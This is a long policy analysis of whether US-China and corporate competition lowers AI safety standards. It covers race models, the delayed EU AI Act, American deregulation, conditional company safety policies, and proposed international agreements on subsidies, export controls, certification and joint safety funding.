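Formal models give the argument some support. In a model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.9 ahead chooses 0.9.

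A lead may also last longer than it first appears. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and must rely on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to catch up. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, but 29 per cent if the leader pauses for those 12 months to work on safety.

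That large reduction depends on the danger from both countries ending when the first one finishes, for example because the winner then stops its rival's project. Otherwise, the follower goes on to build equally dangerous AI with fewer precautions. Even if both countries paused for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 79 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if the first to finish ends the danger. For the lead to make the world much safer, the leader may therefore need the power to stop its rival, which is what the rival fears.

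Gan also estimates what a country could gain by holding its rival back. If the follower's research capacity grew half as fast, roughly the aim of chip controls, the leader would gain 1.3 months. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, through better protection of research secrets, would add 2.9 months and lower the chance of catastrophe by 11 percentage points. But about 7 of those 11 points come from a longer pause, so the leader would lose most of the benefit if it kept developing at full speed.

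The main weakness of the argument that a lead gives a country time for safety is that the country must give up its lead to use that time. A government that wanted the lead for power or profit will be reluctant to do so. It may always think that the danger is still some way off and that a slightly longer lead would be safer. Supporters of the argument would have to explain in advance what would make the country slow down, and who could force it to.

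The country behind may also become more reckless, as the players in the experiment did. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races for risky technologies, finds that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before catching up if the two states are only moderately hostile or the one behind isn't very capable. This finding doesn't cover a rival that is both capable and very hostile, and policies meant to hold a rival back may make it more hostile.

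Such policies can also change what the rival builds. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that American restrictions may have increased the value of AI models that people can run and adapt on their own computers. If Chinese developers publish more of these models as a result, the United States may keep its lead but find AI harder to control, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

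### National control and competition for trust

A government can also argue that it can only regulate AI built within its jurisdiction. It can inspect a domestic data centre, question the staff and order the company to stop. When the American government objected to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the models were offline almost at once. A country that depends on a foreign developer can block the service but can't make the developer change how it trains its models.

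A national rule restrains only the country that adopts it. Gan considers a rule that slows the leading country's developers whenever the monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. If there is no rival, the rule lowers the chance that this country causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, but if a follower is racing, it raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. Most of the delay comes late in the process, so the follower can catch up just when AI is most dangerous. A rule that limits research and requires more safety work from the beginning lowers the chance of a global catastrophe to 41 per cent.

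Governments can also weaken their long-term control over AI by each building a separate industry. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments can restrain AI only if they can track the hardware, and recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated. Today a few companies make the most advanced chips, so a few governments could monitor most of those chips. If every large country made its own, each would have more control over its own developers but be less able to check developers in other countries.

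Finally, rivals might compete to be trusted. Anthropic's founders hoped to start a "race to the top", in which a company that competed on safety would push its rivals to become safer. *Two Anthropics*, a sceptical blog post, argues that this hope now conflicts with what the company has become, after its revenue grew from nothing to about $10 billion a year in three years. Countries could try to compete on safety too, by certifying their AI strictly so that foreign hospitals and banks preferred it.

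But competition for trust improves only the kinds of safety that customers will pay for. A hospital will pay more for a system that misreads fewer scans, but little or nothing extra for one that is less likely to help someone start a pandemic. The hospital also can't easily tell which developers' claims about that danger are true. A country could therefore earn a good reputation for reliable products while its developers kept taking risks that customers don't see.

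## Whether foreign competition has weakened safety rules so far

The race models show how rivalry between countries could lower safety standards, but not whether it has. Evidence that it has would be a case where a government or company dropped, delayed or softened a safety rule and cited foreign competition as the reason, and where other explanations, such as domestic lobbying or the cost of compliance, fit the facts less well.

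The reasons governments give for weakening safety rules are imperfect evidence of their motives. A politician who wants to please a donor may cite competition with China, and an official who fears China may say the aim is to cut paperwork. Dates can help, because a foreign event can't have caused an earlier decision. Rules that governments have not adopted are harder to study. For example, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Britain put off a comprehensive AI bill because policymakers worried about scaring away investors.

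### The delay to the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes effect in stages. Its most detailed requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applicants, as well as safety components in products such as lifts. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table shows the main dates, which come largely from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026.

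| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent | None | December 2026 |

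The EU also softened some duties. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. The new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

The delay will have some lasting effects, because a high-risk system lawfully on sale before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 may therefore avoid rules that would have applied under the original timetable.

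It is less clear that foreign competition caused the delay. The main reason given in the new law is that technical standards, which set out how companies can comply, were late. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and published their first AI Act standard only in October 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to meet the requirements. The law also mentions competitiveness, but mostly in connection with products covered by two sets of rules.

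Outside observers give competition a larger role. In *Europe Scaling Back GDPR and AI Laws*, Tsai (2025) quotes a report in The Verge that the European Commission proposed the changes "under intense pressure from industry and the US government", and to revive slow economic growth. Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the rhetoric around the law was about protecting Europe's competitiveness. But Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU mainly gave itself more time. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) says industry found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

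The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards and other support, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that lawmakers dropped that link and fixed the two dates. They also kept the timetable for general-purpose models, but this is weak evidence against a race because those rules fall mostly on American companies. Competition probably made a delay more attractive, but the missing standards would have been a good reason for one anyway.

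### American federal policy and state laws

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and replaced it three days later with one that promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The following week David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, reacted to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by writing that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

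Party politics explains Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI at least as well as Chinese competition does, which weakens the decision as evidence of a race. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in July 2024, partly because it thought the order imposed left-wing ideas, and DeepSeek did not release R1 until the day Trump revoked the order. China also already had binding AI rules of its own.

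The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters of the measure warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order described a race with adversaries for supremacy.

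Some later federal actions had little to do with foreign rivals. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on software that makes people in photographs appear naked (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The EU was adding a similar ban at the time. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal that singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which the state had already repealed.

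Overriding state laws doesn't necessarily lower safety standards, because Congress could replace them with a national rule. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If either draft passed, people in states without AI laws might gain protection, and people in stricter states might lose some.

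Companies would have reason to oppose state laws even if China had no AI industry, since following many different sets of rules is expensive. Opponents of regulation have invoked China against privacy and competition bills since the mid-2010s. Appeals to competition with China may have helped these campaigns, but commercial interests would probably have led to them anyway.

### American pressure abroad and the Paris summit

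A government may also weaken its rules because a trading partner demands it. Aaronson reports that by 2023 American trade officials were noting that foreign AI regulation could distort trade. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules burdened American companies. Canada dropped a digital services tax that June, after he broke off trade talks. But that tax was not a safety rule, and the EU's main digital laws remain in force despite similar pressure.

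Trade pressure works differently from a race to the bottom. A country under trade pressure relaxes its AI rules to keep selling its cars or steel to Americans, and may do so even if it has no AI developers. To keep those rules, it would need protection from tariffs, which an agreement to slow AI development would not provide.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and accused authoritarian governments of using AI to strengthen their armed forces. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. The organisers had also moved the emphasis away from safety in naming the event the AI Action Summit. The first summit, held in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit, and the one after Paris, held in New Delhi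 in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

The emphasis did change, but the Paris summit had no binding safety rules to weaken. Abiri points out that the only firm commitment in the 2023 summit's declaration was to meet again. The Paris summit is therefore better evidence of a change in what governments wanted to discuss than of lower standards.

### What companies have changed

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all adopted safety policies that let them do less if competitors do less. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, to check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change under this clause.

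In its February 2025 policy, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Because the measures were conditional from the start, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had relied on this clause.

Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor was creating a serious danger without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy added regular public reports on risk.

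These clauses rest on a reasonable argument. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help with cyberattacks, and 90 of them could get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model. The first model's safeguards would then stop only the other ten. But if every company reasons this way, one careless developer can lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's only slows this process. If OpenAI's safeguards were rated 9 out of 10 and the competitor's 5, OpenAI could drop to 6. If the competitor then dropped to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4, provided it judged the extra risk small each time.

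Anthropic's change is the clearest case of competition weakening a safeguard. But Anthropic's main competitors, including OpenAI and Google, are American. The company would have faced much the same pressure even if China had no AI industry, and a treaty between the United States and China would relieve that pressure only if it also restrained American companies.

Foreign competition had a clearer role in Google's decision to allow military uses of its AI. In February 2025 the company dropped its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, according to the AI Now Institute. Google said there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. The change also let Google compete for military contracts, which is reason enough for a company to make it. Unlike the other three policies, which deal with how dangerous a model may be, this one concerned what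 customers may do with AI.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from competition law, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. The request suggests that they would develop AI more slowly if they could trust each other to do the same. The leading companies may also want to protect themselves from new competitors, as the administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies.

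### Rules that have become stricter

Fear of foreign rivals has not always weakened safety rules, and several governments have introduced new ones since 2023. China's rules, introduced in July 2023, require companies to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before releasing them to the public. Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot, according to research that Abiri cites, although later models often passed within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had completed registration.

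China also softened these rules before adopting them. The final version dropped draft requirements that every service get a licence and that companies guarantee accurate answers. Reuters reported that the government wanted to support the industry. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. But the government kept its political censorship, which is the purpose of much of the regulation. The Chinese rules therefore show that a government can slow its own developers during a contest with the United States, but not that it would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

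American states have added rules too. In September 2025 California required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and New York passed a similar law that December. The California law is weaker than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, which opponents had said would help China. Another California law requires developers to disclose what data they train on. A court refused xAI's request to suspend it, and California was defending that decision on appeal in July 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

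The EU's approach has also spread. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, likewise sets stricter duties for riskier uses, though the government postponed fines by at least a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. The EU can influence American companies because they want European customers. A small country has less influence, since a developer might leave its market rather than comply.

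Companies sometimes slow down on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It later reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Neither pause depended on competitors stopping too. But pauses this short set a company back much less than a delay of several months would, so they don't show what OpenAI would do if safety required a long one.

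### Does deregulation bring a lasting advantage?

Abiri argues that weakening safety rules to win a race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", would fail even if the race were real. He rejects the three assumptions he says the strategy depends on: that a country can turn a burst of speed into a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers substantially, and that leading brings more security than weak rules take away.

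He argues that a lead would not last because rivals catch up quickly. On a popular public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. China narrowed these gaps even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power.

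These figures probably exaggerate how far the gap closed. When models get nearly every question right, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Two models might score 90 and 89 per cent on an old test but 60 and 40 per cent on a harder one.

A short lead can also be permanent. Suppose safety tests delay every new model by three months. A country that abolishes them releases each model three months sooner for as long as its rival keeps testing. The benefits then last as long as the risks, whereas Abiri describes the bargain as permanent risks for temporary benefits. Whether three months matter depends on what a country can do in that time, which was also the main uncertainty in the military case for racing.

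Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow developers comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. But this compares one kind of regulation with another, so it doesn't show whether companies would move faster with no regulation. American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after new laws gave them more money and fixed deadlines. This shows that well-funded regulators work faster, but a ten-month review would still be a long delay for an AI developer if a rival can nearly catch up in thirteen months.

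He also gives examples of costly rules. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Baidu's six-month wait shows that AI rules can cause long delays too. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, but cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who mostly blames Europe's weakness in technology on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If she is right, relaxing its digital rules would do little to make Europe more competitive.

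On security, Abiri argues that models without safeguards would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then help people make biological weapons, and eventually escape human control. A country that removes its safeguards would expose its own population to these dangers, and its rivals would soon have the same capabilities anyway. This is his best argument, because it holds even if deregulation does speed up development. But if capabilities spread that fast, a country with strict rules will also face dangerous models from abroad, so its rules will protect it fully only if other countries have similar ones.

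Abiri gives good reasons to doubt that weaker rules would produce a lasting lead, but he doesn't show that safety rules have no drawbacks. A government that valued even a few months' lead very highly could accept most of his evidence and still deregulate.

### What happened to environmental standards

Economists and political scientists have studied for decades whether competition for trade and investment makes governments weaken their pollution rules, and they mostly haven't found a general race to the bottom.

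One reason is that strict rules usually cost industries less than expected. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research in 2017 and found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Abiri goes further and claims that such rules consistently drive innovation, citing a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb. But most of the estimates in that meta-analysis were too close to zero to be statistically significant. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for individual companies.

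Governments respond to their competitors, though not only by lowering standards. The political scientist David Konisky studied how American states enforced federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States reacted to what competing states did, but Konisky did not find that they followed competitors only downward, as they would in a race to the bottom. The economist Daniel Millimet found no race to the bottom after President Reagan gave states more control over environmental policy in the 1980s.

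Large markets can raise standards elsewhere. Carmakers that want to sell in California must meet its strict emission limits, and may find it cheaper to build cleaner cars for everyone than to make two versions. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect". The EU's influence over AI developers works in much the same way.

This history is only partly reassuring about AI. A factory is expensive to move, so its owner will probably stay if pollution rules add 2 per cent to its costs. An AI developer may earn most of its revenue from a model within a year of release, so a six-month delay could cost it half of that revenue. Companies and governments may therefore have stronger reasons to weaken rules in AI than they had in manufacturing.

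The type of harm also matters. People who live near a factory can see and smell its smoke, and they vote in the country that regulates it. The danger that an AI model might help someone start a pandemic is more like the danger from greenhouse gases, which harm the whole world. Voters also have not yet seen an AI-assisted pandemic, which makes it harder for them to recognise what is at stake.

### What the public wants

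Most Americans say they prefer safety to speed in AI development. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness, surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. Seventy-nine per cent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

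Many people therefore want both an American lead in AI and safety rules, but the survey can't show which they would give up if they had to choose. Someone may accept slower development in general but change their mind if told that China is about to overtake the United States. Still, the results make it unlikely that American politicians weakened safety rules because voters demanded it.

Experiments can test whether talk of a race changes people's minds. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and showed some of them short messages about competition with China. People who read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more with cooperating with China than with spending more on military AI. But the researchers did not ask about safety rules, and most people knew much less about AI then than they do now. Researchers could test this better by asking people about one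 specific rule, such as three months of safety testing before release, and telling only half of them that Chinese developers don't have to follow it.

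## Agreements that could limit the harm

If American and Chinese developers both had to spend three months testing a model before release, neither country would fall behind by requiring the tests. No government can arrange this alone, because each can regulate only the developers within its reach. An agreement could, but a treaty that works for mineral exports would be a poor template for one on safety tests.

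### Ceilings and floors

If a policy benefits a country only by harming others, governments should agree to limit it, and the limit can be well short of a ban. In the earlier rare-earth example, China halved its exports from 16 tonnes to 8, which left the world 32 worse off. If an agreement let China cut them only to 12 tonnes, the price would rise to 8 instead of 12, and the world would lose 8 instead of 32. Halving the cut removes three quarters of the loss because buyers give up the least valuable uses first. China would still make a profit of 48, compared with 64 under its own quota and nothing under free trade, so it would be more likely to accept this limit than a ban.

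Countries need to agree on minimum safety standards, because each spends too little on safety when foreigners would get much of the benefit. The standards need only cover dangers that cross borders, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, which threatens every country. Unfair hiring software mostly harms job applicants in the country where companies use it, so each government can decide how strictly to regulate it.

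Agreements don't need to set a maximum or minimum for subsidies that create knowledge or lower costs, though governments may want to coordinate them. A general ban on subsidies could make the world poorer, since every country gained in Wang and colleagues' simulations when all of them subsidised well.

Some agreements would need little enforcement. Rodrik notes that countries that deal with each other repeatedly might cooperate without a treaty, but that a treaty can help them settle on one of several stable outcomes and see who is complying. In some of the race models, each state holds back if it expects the other to, so reliable information may be enough, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement also needs a penalty.

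A country that is winning the contest may refuse to sign, and equal limits would hurt some countries more than others. Rotunno and colleagues estimate that China's subsidies from 2015 to 2023, on their own, would raise its exports in strategic industries by about 12 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for American or European subsidies alone. China would therefore lose more sales under an equal limit on subsidies, while the United States would lose more bargaining power under a limit on chip controls. The two governments might accept both limits together even if each would reject the one that hurt it more.

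The table compares four possible agreements.

| Agreement | Who gains most | Who could check | What a defector would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on subsidies | Taxpayers and rival producers | Auditors of public spending | Extra duties on its exports |
| Limits on export restrictions | Buyers of chips and minerals | Customs and licensing officials | Loss of inputs it buys from other members |
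| Trade tied to safety certification | People exposed to foreign accidents | International inspectors | Import bans and loss of chips |
| Joint funding of safety research or computing | Countries that could not pay alone | The fund's accountants | Loss of computing time, but not of published results |

### Limits on subsidies and export restrictions

An agreement on subsidies would have to limit wasteful support without stopping useful research. For example, it could cap grants at a share of a chip factory's cost but exempt research whose results anyone may use. Taxpayers would save money and unsubsidised rivals would gain sales, but customers would probably pay more for chips.

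Compliance would be hard to check, because governments help firms with cheap loans, land and tax relief as well as grants. Rotunno and colleagues left tax cuts out of their estimates partly because a budgeted figure doesn't show how much firms received. Inspectors would have the same problem, and a strict cap on grants might push governments towards less visible support. Members could respond to a breach with extra duties on subsidised chips, but duties would be hard to apply to AI services such as chatbots.

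Rodrik would rather regulate how governments decide on subsidies. He suggests requiring an economic cost-benefit analysis and leaving the choice to the government. Compliance would be easy to check, and the analysis might expose programmes that waste taxpayers' money. The requirement wouldn't stop a subsidy that takes profits from a foreign rival, because an honest analysis would show that the country gains.

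Governments could limit export restrictions by agreeing on a maximum cut in exports, several months' notice of any cut, and a narrow exception for security. The limit would have to cover taxes and licences as well as quotas, since any of them can raise the price. Customs records would show how much a country had shipped, but not whether a shortfall came only from the seller's restrictions or partly from the buyer's, as with Nvidia's H200 chip.

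If a member broke the limit, the others could withhold inputs they supply, as China did with magnets. Threatening to do this can work within weeks. But carrying out the threat does the kind of harm the agreement is meant to prevent, and a country that supplies nothing scarce can't make the threat.

The security exception would be the hardest part of an agreement to write. Rodrik imagines a rule for trade restrictions in general that would require a government to publish its security case, with advice from economists and security experts, and to let opponents reply. Officials making such a case for chip controls would be under pressure to separate their military aims from their commercial ones, though they would want to keep some evidence secret. Rodrik doubts that any such rule would have changed President Trump's tariffs.

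### The dispute over Airbus and Boeing

Governments have tried to limit subsidies in a high-technology industry before. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to cap direct government support at 33 per cent of the cost of developing a new large airliner. In October 2004 the United States withdrew from that agreement and complained to the WTO about European support for Airbus, including government loans. The EU immediately complained about American support for Boeing, including research funding and tax breaks.

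WTO judges found that both the United States and the EU had broken the rules. In October 2019 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion a year of European trade, and a year later they allowed the EU to do the same against about $4 billion a year of American trade. Both sides put tariffs on aircraft and on unrelated goods, such as European wine and American tractors. In June 2021 they suspended the tariffs for five years. They said they would finance their aircraft makers on market terms and make the results of fully government-funded research widely available where the law allowed. They also agreed to work together against unfair support in other countries, with China's growing aircraft industry in mind.

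The main lesson is that penalties can come too late to deter the spending they target. In the aircraft dispute, fifteen years passed between the first complaint and the first authorised retaliation. A late settlement was still useful because aircraft manufacturers sell the same basic design for decades. An AI model may earn most of its revenue within a year, so a subsidised developer could win its market, and perhaps lose it again, before a panel ruled. An AI agreement would need to require governments to announce large subsidies in advance and wait a few weeks for a review.

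The politics would also be harder. The United States and the EU are allies, and by 2021 both were worried about a third competitor. The United States and China have no comparable rival in AI to bring them together, though a serious accident might.

In both aircraft and AI, subsidies harm rival producers but benefit customers. Airlines and their passengers took no part in the negotiations over Airbus and Boeing, and an agreement between the leading AI producers could similarly neglect their customers.

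### Safety certification as a condition of trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for a safety floor. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum safety standards and show that it could enforce them. Members would import AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified, and would not export inputs such as advanced chips to uncertified countries.

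Aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the American aviation regulator can bar airlines whose government doesn't meet them. China recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the same standards.

Under the plan, a developer would need a licence from its national regulator to train a model above a certain size. Trager and colleagues give the example of 10²⁴ calculations, and expect the threshold to change as training methods improve. The developer would describe its data, hardware and training procedures in advance, and either the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the dangers. The regulator could check that the training ran on the declared hardware, and would control access to the finished model.

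International inspectors would mostly assess the regulators. This would protect trade secrets, which are a serious concern because some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to acquire technology. Countries without enough experts could ask the new organisation to monitor their companies.

In the race-to-the-bottom example from the section on rivalry, a country gained 3 by dropping a safety measure. If the penalty were losing its certificate, and with it exports worth 4, the country would do better to keep the measure. In the shared-risk example it gained 5, so the lost exports would have to be worth more than 5.

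Other countries must believe that members will impose the penalty, even though members would lose trade too. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Each member would write the trade restrictions into its own law, so that they applied unless politicians changed them. Founding members would find this harder to accept than a voluntary promise.

The scheme could also collapse if a large market left. Suppose any country would save 5 by leaving, but lose 1 for each tenth of the world market that remained inside. With 80 per cent of the market inside, a country that left would lose 8, so everyone stays. If countries with 40 per cent of the world market then leave, the loss drops to 4, and the rest have a reason to follow. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets might be enough to cause this. The United States and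 China are obvious candidates.

Both also have reasons to stay out. Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be necessary for receiving advanced chips but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. If the United States kept denying chips to China after it was certified, China would lose much of its incentive to comply. To attract powerful states, the organisation could give them permanent board seats or votes in proportion to their economies, but smaller countries might then see it as a tool of the powerful.

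Import bans are also hard to enforce. Customs officers can stop a robot, but they can't stop a download or see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. The plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving its most dangerous project into a military laboratory. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expected military agreements to take longer and hoped that civilian rules would provide practice for them.

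A small group of countries could agree on rules without waiting for everyone else. Their combined market would have to be large enough that developers elsewhere would follow the rules to gain access. Otherwise, the rules would burden the members while others ignored them.

### Paying for safety research together

Joint funding is a smaller commitment for governments, because it doesn't restrict what their developers may do. In the earlier example of a global public good, each contribution of 1 brought every country only 0.05, so no country would pay alone. But if 21 of the 100 countries each contributed 1, each of them would get back 1.05, slightly more than it paid, even if the other 79 gave nothing.

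Each of the 21 countries would still prefer to let another take its place. The agreement could prevent this by taking effect only when 21 countries had signed and lapsing if any of them left. Members could also share something they can deny to outsiders, such as computing time. If a country's share of the computing time was worth more than 0.95 to it, it would be better off contributing whatever the others did.

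Members can easily verify payments into a shared fund, but they need to take more care over how the money is used. If the fund paid for a shared supercomputer and researchers used it to build more capable models, it could intensify the race. Members could reserve the machine for safety work and publish the results, but some discoveries, such as better ways to make a model follow instructions, improve both safety and performance.

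The fund could help if it found faster safety methods, even though it would not stop anyone from wanting to be first. A developer in a hurry might still adopt a test that took two days instead of two months.

### What governments and companies have promised

Several initiatives appeared in the last months of 2026. None creates legal duties, and their announced terms don't limit subsidies or export controls.

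| Initiative | Supporters | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump and six American companies | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Signed on 29 September |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nine governments and nine companies, as listed on 10 November | Common testing methods, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms | Signed on 9 November and open to others |
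| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks | Planned for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Global framework on AI risks | Proposed by the UN Secretary-General | Risk management with independent oversight | Requested within a year |

The White House Accord is a promise by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to their own government, not an agreement between states. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In early December Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside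 auditors by the end of the year.

The accord may still weaken one cause of lower standards, competition among American developers. If all of them pay for auditors, none is at a disadvantage for doing so. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that hires a lenient auditor, and it doesn't cover Chinese developers.

The governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call on the first day, along with ten companies, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American Treasury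 Secretary joined the discussions.

The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks, to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also committed to obeying safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a government with weak standards can comply without changing them. A French safety group, CeSIA, told Stanciuc's publication that the declaration lacked teeth.

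The declaration's most useful contribution may be its signatories' agreement to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to work towards common testing methods. A certification scheme would need both, because inspectors can't compare two countries' regulators if each measures danger differently. The declaration also says laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. If foreign victims could collect compensation, developers would have to take account of harm they can now largely ignore.

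On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes the proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact. The G20 is a promising place for it because both the United States and China are members. They would have to agree on what human control requires as well as on the principle, because a government can say that humans control its AI while disagreeing with others about what that means.

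António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the broadest proposal. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported. A UN process would give a say to countries with no AI industry, which bear some of the risk but have little influence over developers. It would also let many governments delay or weaken the framework.

### How much should stay national?

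Rodrik would reserve binding international rules for beggar-thy-neighbour policies and global public goods. He would leave most subsidies, data localisation and product rules to each country, even when they hurt foreigners. He argues that international officials often lack the local knowledge to tell a useful industrial policy from a wasteful one, and that democracies should be free to make their own mistakes. He also warns that large companies can capture international negotiations. In the United States, drugmakers lead the lobbying on trade, and he thinks such firms have shaped global patent rules in their own interest.

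Trager and colleagues argue, in effect, that one country's mistakes with AI may harm others. People can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere, thieves can copy it, and criminals could release a virus far from the laboratory where AI helped design it. If each government regulated alone, some countries would probably have inadequate rules, and everyone else would be exposed to the results.

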